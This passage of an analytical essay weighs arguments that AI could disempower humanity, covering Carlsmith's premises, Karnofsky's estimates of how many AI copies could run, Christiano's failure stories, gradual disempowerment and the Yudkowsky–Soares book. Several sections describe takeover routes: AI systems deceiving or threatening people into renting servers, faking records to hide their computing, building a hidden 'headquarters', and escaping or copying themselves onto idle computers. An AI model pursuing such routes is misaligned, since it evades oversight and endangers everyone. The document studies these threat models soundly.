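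Carlsmith explained his concern most clearly in his reply to Aschenbrenner, where he distinguished two worries. In the first, a single misaligned system that is much smarter and more capable than everyone else takes over the world. In the second, misaligned systems in general are "much smarter and more capable" than people who cooperate as well as one can realistically expect and use whatever tools they can control. He said the second was the report's main concern and required neither foom nor a single dominant system.

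He is right about that. But "much smarter and more capable" than cooperating people and their tools is far above the APS standard, which requires superiority over the best humans at some set of tasks. A system that fits this description need not be far superhuman, because people who cooperate only as well as one can realistically expect may do worse than the best human organisations. The description also applies only if nobody finds a way to align such systems while keeping them competitive. Still, Carlsmith answered a reviewer's challenge to the fifth premise by describing systems that none of his six premises mention.

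In the same exchange, Carlsmith considered the possibility that people fail to build aligned APS systems but keep up with misaligned ones through other advantages, such as non-agentic AI tools, cybersecurity, control of computing power and existing armies. He thought this looked mostly like "a temporary fix if it works at all", at least if the most advanced systems "continue to escalate in capability". He also suspected that there is only a narrow range of capability in which systems could frighten the world into a moratorium but could not take over.

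This position makes sense. The systems that do the first trillion dollars of damage need not be the ones that disempower humanity, and if people barely cope with the first systems, later ones may be too much for them. But the position needs a claim about further progress, which the six premises don't include. Ten or twenty years of ordinary rather than explosive improvement might be enough, provided that people's means of control didn't improve as quickly.

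So Carlsmith's own defence of the 40% relies at least partly on systems well above the APS standard. Someone might still be able to justify a similar figure without them. Carlsmith also describes people handing power to AI systems because the systems are useful, which could happen with systems of fairly ordinary ability if there were enough of them.

### Testing the charge about the reader's picture

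Carlsmith's report gives readers a picture of superintelligence, which may help to persuade them. Carlsmith writes in the abstract that "creating agents much more intelligent than us is playing with fire". The introduction lists the six premises and then discusses this idea for several pages.

In those pages, Carlsmith argues that human intelligence transformed the planet, with Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider among his examples, even though the human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Computers don't have these limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock can tick about two billion times, roughly ten million times faster. Carlsmith thinks comparisons like this make the possibility of "very dramatic differences in ability" especially salient. He closes the section by describing agents "much more intelligent than humans"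 as potent forces in the world.

Premise 1 requires much less capability than the earlier comparison with chimpanzees suggests. A reader who still has that comparison in mind at premise 5 could easily imagine humanity sharing the chimpanzees' fate, even though the systems in question might be excellent at hacking but mediocre at engineering.

Carlsmith acknowledges this gap in footnote 14. He says that a full version of the backdrop needs more detail than he has given, and that it perhaps "requires fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than the condition for advanced capabilities implies. He also points out that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, so comparing an AI with one unaided person may be misleading. These concessions are substantial, because the intuition that building such agents is dangerous may apply less strongly, or not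 at all, to some of the systems that satisfy premise 1. Few readers will remember this footnote from the introduction when they assign a probability to premise 5.

In his defence, Carlsmith explains in another footnote that by "more intelligent" he just means better at things like planning, learning and communicating. This modest definition doesn't require a Bostrom-style superintelligence or any particular multiple of human ability. He also criticises the chimpanzee argument. He deliberately worded premise 1 to include weaker systems, but his own preferred threshold would be machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He doesn't think the threat requires systems that capable, but they are evidently closer to what he imagines.

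The text can show that the picture is available to readers, but not how much it influences them. To measure that influence, researchers could give one group the whole report and another group only the definitions, the premises and the section on correction, then compare the groups' credences in premise 5. A large difference would support the charge.

Even then, the charge would need rewording. It suggests that readers add something that isn't in the argument, but the exchange with Aschenbrenner shows that Carlsmith himself has much smarter systems in mind when he defends premise 5. Readers who do the same have understood him correctly, though they may overlook that premise 1 doesn't establish that such systems will be possible.

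### Thorstad's complaint about weaker singularity claims

Thorstad has a sharper complaint about other defenders of AI risk. In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, he described two responses to his work on the singularity hypothesis. One was sympathetic. He recalled that by around 2020, people were coming to see the hypothesis as a very strong claim that was not well grounded in data, while other arguments for concern about AI were getting better.

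The other response annoyed Thorstad. People online had started to defend what they called the "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI will improve, though not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and will reach artificial general intelligence, though not necessarily a level orders of magnitude above humans. Thorstad regards this as an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. He said that until recently everyone had agreed on what a singularity was, and that those who use the weak version cite nobody for the definition. He thinks they added the word "weak" to back away from what people had said.

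He has a point about the label. It is confusing to keep a hypothesis's name after removing the acceleration and the predicted break in human history. But the complaint doesn't fit Carlsmith very well, because he never claimed to defend a singularity hypothesis of any strength, and he gave his replacement argument its own premises and credences so that people could discuss it separately.

A smaller disagreement concerns the argument's history. Thorstad lists the singularity hypothesis first among the three key claims of the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument. Carlsmith mentions that several writers, including Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, have suggested that arguments for AI risk have "shifted" or "drifted" over time. He sees some of this, but says the basic thrust has stayed much the same for him. Both could be right, since an intelligence explosion may have been essential to the best-known version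 of the argument but not to everyone's reasons for worrying. In any case, the history doesn't settle whether premise 5 is likely.

### Which premise carries the capability claim

Thorstad's 2026 paper is mainly a critique of instrumental convergence, in particular the claim that many kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity. In passing, Thorstad also treats premise 1 as a claim about systems with the power to disempower humanity. Thorstad had used the same words for the premise in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

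Carlsmith's wording requires only the APS standard, but Thorstad's reading is understandable. The shorter wording refers to "relevantly powerful" systems, and their power is most obviously relevant to disempowering humanity. Carlsmith himself encourages this reading when he opens his discussion of premise 1 by saying that people need to become able to build "relevantly dangerous" systems.

Other arguments do start by claiming that AI could be powerful enough to disempower humanity. The first premise of Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* is that people could in practice build such AI by 2100. Someone who doubts that AI could be so powerful would be disputing that premise.

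In Carlsmith's argument, the same doubt applies to premise 5 rather than premise 1, which changes what counts as evidence. Forecasts of AI progress and results on difficult tasks bear directly on premise 1 but only indirectly on premise 5, which also depends on how strong the opposition is and how people respond. The works Thorstad cites against premise 1 include his own paper on the singularity hypothesis. But in that paper he is prepared to grant that AI may "meaningfully approach human intelligence", and disputes that it will then far surpass it. Granting this doesn't concede that APS systems will exist, but it leaves little reason to think they can't be built. The paper therefore counts against premise 1 only if that premise requires AI far beyond human ability.

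Where the objection is counted also affects the arithmetic. Suppose that disempowerment requires systems well above the APS standard, that such systems exist in half of the worlds where the first four premises hold, and that they disempower humanity in 80% of the worlds where they exist. The credence in premise 5 should then be 40%, and the chance of disempowerment is 13.5% × 40%, or 5.4%, as in Carlsmith's table. A defender who keeps the low standard in premise 1 but pictures only the stronger systems at premise 5 will use 80% and get 10.8%, which ignores the chance that the stronger systems never exist. A critic who halves premise 1 to account for that chance, and then uses 40% at premise 5 for the same reason, counts it twice and gets 2.7%.

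Moving the capability claim into premise 1 would also change the probabilities of the premises in between, so we could not simply keep Carlsmith's other five estimates. Carlsmith says less capable systems have a harder time getting and keeping power, so they have stronger incentives to cooperate with humans and make do with what humans give them. If premise 1 required systems that could disempower humanity, premise 4 would probably become more likely, because such systems would have more to gain from seeking power.

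Premise 5 concerns the combined power-seeking of every misaligned system in use, and there could be millions of them. A critic who accepts premise 1 as Carlsmith wrote it but doubts premise 5 must therefore also show more than that one APS system would lose to a well-defended state.

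## How systems near human level might disempower humanity together

A single system slightly better than the best human experts would probably lose a fight with a government, but several hundred million such systems might not. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He summarises Bostrom's argument from "cognitive superpowers" but doesn't think the danger depends on it. He argues that systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

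### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training an AI model takes far more computing than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies of the model. Karnofsky imagines that in about 2036 somebody builds a system that can do anything a person working remotely by computer can do. His computing figures come from Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report, known as "biological anchors", and are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

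- Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years.

So the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took three months, the same computers could run about 1.3 billion copies at a time.

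The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy, and both are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the Cotra report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training compute would reduce the number of copies to 32 million. He points out that central estimates for both would give more copies than his own figures, though at a later date.

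Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on each computer, which might lead to "explosive growth in the number of AIs". That last step is the sort of feedback loop Carlsmith declines to assume, but the first 300 million copies don't depend on it.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now estimate the size of an AI workforce from actual hardware. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gave an estimate of about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million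 people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two methods.

OpenAI's computers for running models could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. That would be enough to run about 1.2 million copies of a human-level AI, using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs. The same computers would take about 270 years to do the 10³⁰ FLOP he assumed for training. If human-level AI arrives earlier and with much less computing than he assumed, its developer will start with far fewer copies.

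A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the world's supply of AI chips using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, from 2025 through 2027. The chips could run 33 to 171 million sessions of the best models at once, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because the sessions run day and night, they would supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips would supply the hours of 8 billion employees.

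AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* concerns a single leading company. By the end of 2027, it expects that company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Converting each figure into 40-hour weeks makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Computers counted | Equivalent in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those that train one human-level system in a year, around 2036 | 1.3 billion |
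| Epoch AI | Those OpenAI used to run models in 2025 | About 7 million |
| Li and Bye | AI chips made worldwide in 2025–2027, running the best models | 140–700 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one leading company's, at the end of 2027 | 210 million, counting only speed and hours |

Karnofsky's total was therefore far too high for any one developer in 2025, and is somewhat above what the world's new chips could support with the best models through 2027. That gap may close. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold every year, the rate Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about two and a half years. Li found that computing capacity alone grew only 2.6-fold.

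These figures count hours and don't measure the quality of the work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, whereas Karnofsky's argument is about systems that would meet it.

### From numbers to power

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a similar population of AI systems.

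Karnofsky thinks the systems would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of success, and would meanwhile look for somewhere to run where people couldn't switch off their computers, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buying land for them. They might fake a company's records so that its computers seemed busy with ordinary work, or offer a government something in exchange for protection. From this headquarters, they could earn money, build robots and develop weapons. If people ran only a few AI systems, one that escaped could rent idle computers and copy itself onto them.

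The number of AI copies supports this conclusion less than Karnofsky suggests. The United States has 342 million people, about 100 million of them knowledge workers, and very powerful armed forces, yet it could not permanently disempower everybody else. Karnofsky's copies would begin with no army or territory, on computers that belong to someone else. But they might coordinate much more closely than a country can, and people's reliance on AI might place them inside their opponents' companies, laboratories and armies. Karnofsky assumes the coordination at the outset, by imagining systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity".

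### Dependence before any conflict

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tells a two-part story in *What failure looks like* (2019) about how that reliance could go wrong. He thinks failure probably won't look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

In the first part, AI makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure. A campaign can try thousands of messages to find out which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As institutions hand over more decisions to AI, they meet their targets in ways that defeat the targets' purpose. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers manipulate investors into thinking their money is changing the world.

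In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice problems for a while and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so they use AI to fix the problems too, again giving it targets it can measure. Many people are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

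In the second part, training produces some systems that want influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training might select for such systems, since doing well in training is a good way to get influence. They make themselves useful while law enforcement, government and the armed forces become more automated. Eventually, people could not recover from many of these systems failing together, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a few failures that worsen the disruption, and other systems stop cooperating. People might also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order that the systems ignore.

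Christiano has since put more weight on how little people would understand by then. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that in the most likely dangerous scenarios, very few humans understand the most important domains. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he describes people building a collective system "much more powerful than humans" and eventually being unable to reverse what they have done, because almost all the actors in the world are AIs that don't want it reversed.

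Richard Ngo objected in the comments on the 2019 post that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. World leaders are unlikely to all launch coups on the same day, even though they could. Wei Dai replied that seizures of power can spread without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords. To Ngo, coordination among enough systems to cause a catastrophe seemed difficult if each had the power of a company, and fairly easy if each had the power of a country. On his view, a few strong systems are more dangerous than many weak ones, which is a problem for an argument that relies on there being many systems.

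Another commenter, Carl Shulman, complained that the post left readers thinking no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow fairly soon, "mostly because of the singularity". In his story, people lose control before the intelligence explosion he expected, so the explosion doesn't cause the loss, but it would make the loss much harder to reverse.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop something close to the first part of Christiano's story into a full argument about the economy, culture and states. They think these systems serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so an economy that neglected its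 workers and customers would fail.

AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Once workers expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which makes the replacement more likely. Strikes achieve nothing when AI can do the work, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Pressure from one area can also undermine attempts to protect people in another, since companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

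Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome for the economy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic power, until almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This doesn't require a system far beyond human ability, but it does require AI that can replace people in nearly every role at lower cost. That requirement is broader than Carlsmith's APS condition.

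Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that competitors will displace those who resist. But this is a prediction about who would win a political struggle, and they don't have evidence that competition always beats organised resistance. Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance would succeed either. He makes a stronger case that the future could take paths other than steady decline.

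### Which routes fit premise 5

Premise 5 begins "Some of this power-seeking", where "this" refers to the misaligned power-seeking in premise 4. A scenario in which humanity is disempowered therefore supports premise 5 only if misaligned power-seeking causes the disempowerment.

Karnofsky's copies fit, since he stipulates that they are trying to overthrow humanity, and no single copy has to win. However, his argument is about what would happen if the systems coordinated, and a credence in premise 5 has to include the chance that they don't. Suppose they coordinate against people in 40% of the worlds where the first four premises hold, and succeed in 80% of those cases. This route then adds 32 percentage points to the probability of premise 5 given the first four. Using the 80% alone would assume that the systems coordinate, which is most of what is in dispute.

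The second part of Christiano's story also fits. In it, people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one, so the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 might come only with the final collapse, too late to serve as a warning.

The first part is harder to classify. An AI told to maximise profit is engaged in misaligned power-seeking if it plans to capture its regulators, which its designers never intended, but not if it only gives good lobbying advice to executives who then do the lobbying themselves. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose target no longer matches what people want and one that is pursuing something else.

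Kulveit and colleagues say gradual disempowerment could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. It could therefore happen even if alignment turned out to be easy and Carlsmith's third premise was false. It is still a reason to worry about AI, because it may be an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't justify raising the 40% for premise 5. Someone who gives it a 3% chance in worlds where the six premises don't all hold should instead add three points to Carlsmith's total of 5.1%. Getting the same increase through premise 5 would mean raising that premise to about 63%, even though nothing about power-seeking had changed.

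Defining power-seeking more broadly would not necessarily help a defender of the argument, because premise 4 covers only misaligned systems. Thorstad points out that a leading mathematical result defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which even a selfless agent would want. In that sense, a delivery company's AI seeks power whenever it rents another computer, but it isn't misaligned if the company wanted it to do so.

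*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats gradual drift and the actions of a single AI as independent routes to the same condition, in which people have formal authority but no actual control. It concludes that the condition should concern us more than the route. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to worry, but the route matters to anyone estimating the probability of premise 5 or choosing what to do. Better alignment could stop a coordinated revolt without affecting the economic drift.

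The drift can also fall short of what the premise requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. People who had lost most of their economic influence but could still vote to tax and regulate AI companies would meet only the first condition. And if a few hundred owners kept real control over the systems, almost all of humanity might be powerless, but other people, rather than AI, would have disempowered them.

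Even so, gradual dependence indirectly makes premise 5 more likely. Misaligned systems that people already depended on would need less ability to take over, just as palace guards need less force than outsiders to depose a king. This is the best argument that systems of fairly ordinary intelligence could succeed, and it doesn't depend on Karnofsky's numbers.

### Whether a large population is a superintelligence

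A critic can answer that superintelligence has come back under another name. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of it:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Their combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.
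- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Karnofsky uses "superintelligence" for abilities "vastly beyond those of humans", which his AI copies don't have individually. But a large enough population of them would be a collective superintelligence, and if they also thought fifty times faster than people, each could do a year's thinking in about a week. A critic can therefore object that a population small enough to be ordinary hasn't been shown to be able to defeat humanity, while one big and fast enough to do so would be a superintelligence, which the argument wasn't supposed to need.

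Karnofsky's starting population of 300 million copies is far below Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence, which he illustrates with a planet that has a million times as many people as Earth. The copies would add about 6% to the working-age population, or perhaps a quarter allowing for their longer hours. But they would far outnumber the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. If they really could work as one organisation, they might be a far-superhuman system, one that far outperforms the best human organisations, while remaining well short of a collective superintelligence. So there is a position between the two sides of the dilemma, but an argument that takes it relies on far-superhuman systems.

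The argument that many systems near human level could disempower humanity together doesn't have to rely on the singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad disputes, because a company can get a hundred million AI workers by buying chips. It comes closer to relying on that hypothesis if the AI population has to grow through AI research on AI, as in Karnofsky's later steps. Other versions of the argument depend more explicitly on intelligence. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) includes a gradual route to control in its outline of the standard argument, but AI systems accumulate resources on that route because of their "far greater intelligence".

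If two people agree about what 300 million copies could do in a year and disagree only about whether to call them a superintelligence, their disagreement is verbal, and they can give premise 5 the same credence. More often, people disagree about what the copies could do, and agreeing on a name would not resolve that.

Identical copies of an AI system may share many of the same flaws. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that the biases of today's models are highly correlated across instances. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. A population of similar copies would be less inventive than its size implies, and a trick that fooled one copy might fool all of them. Shared flaws could also help the systems, since a fault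 that turned one copy against people could turn millions at the same time. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, which would reduce both effects.

Coordination is uncertain for similar reasons. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share their work without years of training, and Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies that can divide up a task may not want the same outcome. Two copies might be rivals if each cares about its own task, such as maximising the profits of the company that runs it. Karnofsky's argument depends on copies being both able and willing to coordinate without people noticing.

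Extra copies of an AI system help with work they can divide, such as searching software for security holes, but they help much less when physical steps have to happen in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes and test them one after another. Similarly, if building a weapon takes twenty month-long experiments in sequence, a more capable system might manage with fewer, and extra copies of a less capable one can't always make up for lacking that ability. The copies would also need computers that other people want. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so idle machines may be harder to find than Karnofsky supposed.

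Finally, AI systems without enough robots would need people to work for them. Christiano expects many humans to sympathise with AI systems in a conflict, and the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario depends on people to rent the servers and buy the land. Most of these people needn't know who they are working for, since renting servers to a secret population of AIs can look just like renting them to a trading firm. Manufacturing weapons is harder to disguise, and any accomplice who knows the truth could report it.

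## Superintelligence as a stated premise, reached without an explosion

Some of the people most worried about AI say the danger comes from AI that thinks far better than people do, and don't try to show that systems near human level could defeat humanity. They also deny that such AI has to arrive through an intelligence explosion. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds both views. He wrote a long review of Carlsmith's 2021 report, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

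### What Soares thinks a takeover requires

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, puts the risk at 77% or more, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%. The document includes Carlsmith's inline replies, which makes it unusually helpful for seeing where the two disagree.

Soares distinguishes an AI that can make a lot of money on the stock market from one that could wipe out humanity "in an afternoon". He thinks they differ mainly in the depth and quality of their thinking. His standard example is nanotechnology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, show that molecular machinery can build things to order. He thinks a mind that understood protein folding well enough could design tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. It could get money anonymously over the internet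 and hire people there to do the laboratory work.

Soares also believes that abilities jump as thinking improves. Getting 90% of the way through designing such a machine doesn't produce 90% of its effect. He expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If he is right, the number of copies in Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions, matters much less than how well each copy thinks.

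Carlsmith wasn't sure about the 90% example. The first aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to build ones that could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. Nanotechnology that almost worked might also be useful. He found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing, and accepted that there might be a big gap in quality between a model and one ten times its size.

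Soares replaces the APS standard with his own: the systems he worries about can carry out "long and deep cognitive chains, sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff". He warns that some of the disagreement might come from this substitution. Carlsmith asked what the scary stuff was. When he tried to imagine how one system could gain a decisive advantage, nanotechnology and biotechnology often seemed uniquely frightening, especially combined with almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he said, "the stories get harder to tell", and his examples of harder stories were persuasion, economic productivity and seizing conventional weapons.

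Those examples are close to the "more mundane abilities" that Thorstad thinks need a much longer argument. Carlsmith was discussing a single dominant system, so he didn't concede anything about large populations of systems. But he and Thorstad agree on where the difficulty lies for a single system. Soares avoids it by assuming the stronger abilities, so his case is only as strong as the claim that AI will have them.

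Carlsmith also noticed that recursive self-improvement was missing from Soares's account, and asked whether it mattered. Soares answered that if people lost control of a dangerous system, self-improvement might make it more frightening surprisingly quickly. But his expectation that people will build such a system doesn't rely strongly on earlier AI speeding up the research. He thinks the endgame will already have begun by the time AI contributes much to AI progress. This feedback might decide whether it lasts three months or three years, but he thinks the length affects humanity's chances much less than how well prepared people are when it starts.

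### How wide the dangerous band is

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises leave room for systems that are strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower everyone. Soares thinks this band of capability is narrow and that developers will probably miss it. They might spend years taking a system from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey in some domain, then in a weekend pass the point where its thinking becomes dangerous. He also thinks that a trillion dollars, or even ten trillion, is not so much money these days.

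Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a closer correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment. But the 2022 text keeps the premise's probability at 40%.

They disagreed more about what people would do if an AI landed inside the band. Soares expected them to waste the warning. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that it wouldn't even lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. AI has far richer defenders than that research does. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions against nuclear power after the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

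He then imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people before the survivors stop it by shutting down the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could readily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough to change minds, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to kill everyone.

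Whether the band is narrow depends partly on how fast capability grows. Suppose that, on an invented measure, a system needs four times as much capability to disempower humanity as to do a trillion dollars of damage. AI would cross the band in one year if capability doubled every six months, and in ten years if it doubled every five years. In the slower case, many developers would have systems inside the band during the crossing.

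Soares gives two possible reasons for expecting a narrow band. He says he may be more inclined than Carlsmith to expect rapid gains, which would shorten the time systems spend in the band. Or the usefulness of thinking may change sharply as its quality slowly improves, which would make the band narrow. Only the second reason applies if progress is slow. Such a sharp change is plausible for a weapon that either works or doesn't, but much less so for a takeover through money and political influence, where a system would probably have many partial successes and failures first.

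### The book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*). This makes such a superintelligence sufficient for catastrophe but leaves open whether weaker AI would be too. As Adler points out in a review of the book, the claim therefore gives no reason to expect catastrophe if progress tapers out before superintelligence.

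In an online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument needs AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, but that how fast this happens doesn't matter much to the outcome. They think a sudden jump is fairly likely, and offer human evolution as evidence. The human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and grew gradually to three or four times the size, yet a huge gap in ability opened up quite fast by evolutionary standards. They say a similar jump could come from AI that builds better AI, but also from fixing a missing ability, such as long-term memory. They see the possibility of a jump as a reason to act early.

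The writer Clara Collier complained in *More Was Possible* that the book hardly explains the idea of an intelligence explosion, even though, in Collier's view, everything that follows depends on it. Vaniver (2025), commenting on *More Was Possible* on the forum LessWrong, replied that the book's own takeover story doesn't use one. Sable, the AI in the story, considers improving itself explosively and decides that it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

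In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to the review, Collier gave up the original wording but kept a weaker charge, that the book still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and the ones before it. In the book's story, engineers leave Sable to think overnight, and it comes up with an escape plan that gets around its training. If this was a sudden change, the book relies on a discontinuity. If Sable was only doing more of what earlier models did, Collier asks why the lessons people learned from controlling those models wouldn't help contain it.

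Another commenter answered that Sable's abilities differ from earlier models' only in degree, and that developers' safeguards have failed in surprising ways many times before. That is a good reason to expect some safeguards to fail, but not to expect them all to fail at the same time, especially if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* has a better reply, which doesn't require a jump in capability. It argues that people may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they still won't have experience with one strong enough to succeed. It's true that some system has to be the first that could succeed, however gradual the progress. But how much people learn from the failed attempts depends on how close those systems were to being able to succeed. Small steps should make the lessons more reliable, though they can't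 guarantee that the last step will be safe.

A discontinuity therefore matters a great deal to the claim that everyone will certainly die, but much less to the claim that the risk is serious. Collier makes this point, and would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of AI takeover at something like 1% to 40% and wants mechanisms to slow an intelligence explosion. He is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, even though he takes an explosion seriously and they say their argument doesn't need one.

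### Where other arguments put the claim about power

Every argument that AI could disempower humanity must include the claim that AI would be powerful enough to do so. This claim appears at different points in the main versions of the argument, which also differ on how powerful AI would have to be.

| Argument | Where AI's power over humanity comes in | Does it need superintelligence? | Does it need an explosion? |
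|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Premise 5, after a lower standard in premise 1 | Not as stated | No |
| Dung | Premise 1 | No | No |
| Grace | The final step, by a rapid or a gradual route | No, though some versions of the rapid route do | Only in one version of the rapid route |
| Bales and colleagues | The question of why power-seeking AI would succeed | Only in one of three answers | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The condition "if anyone builds it" | Yes | No |

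Dung's argument is the most explicit. Its first premise is about AI that is capable of disempowering humanity in the strong sense that it would succeed whenever it tried, much as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary player. This makes the last premise, that such an AI will succeed if it tries, almost true by definition.

This makes the argument clear, but the first premise assumes a lot. Whether an AI would succeed also depends on its opponents, so the premise is partly a prediction about governments, armies and other AI systems when it tries. Dung argues that people could build AI with roughly human or greater abilities in all areas, mainly because language models have improved rapidly. Dung then argues that such an AI could win because software is fast and tireless, copies easily, and may control important infrastructure. Dung thinks that even many systems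 that excel only in some powerful domains could win, but says much less about the chance that they would lose. Someone who doubts Carlsmith's fifth premise will doubt Dung's first for the same reasons.

For Grace, a "superhuman" AI only has to be somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She divides the final step of the argument into two branches. In the rapid branch, AI destroys humanity with extraordinary abilities, which it might have from the start or gain in an intelligence explosion. This branch also includes a system only slightly cleverer than people that comes up with a very destructive idea by chance. In the gradual branch, AI accumulates power and resources until it controls the future. The argument needs only one of these branches, so showing that an explosion is impossible would refute just part of the rapid branch.

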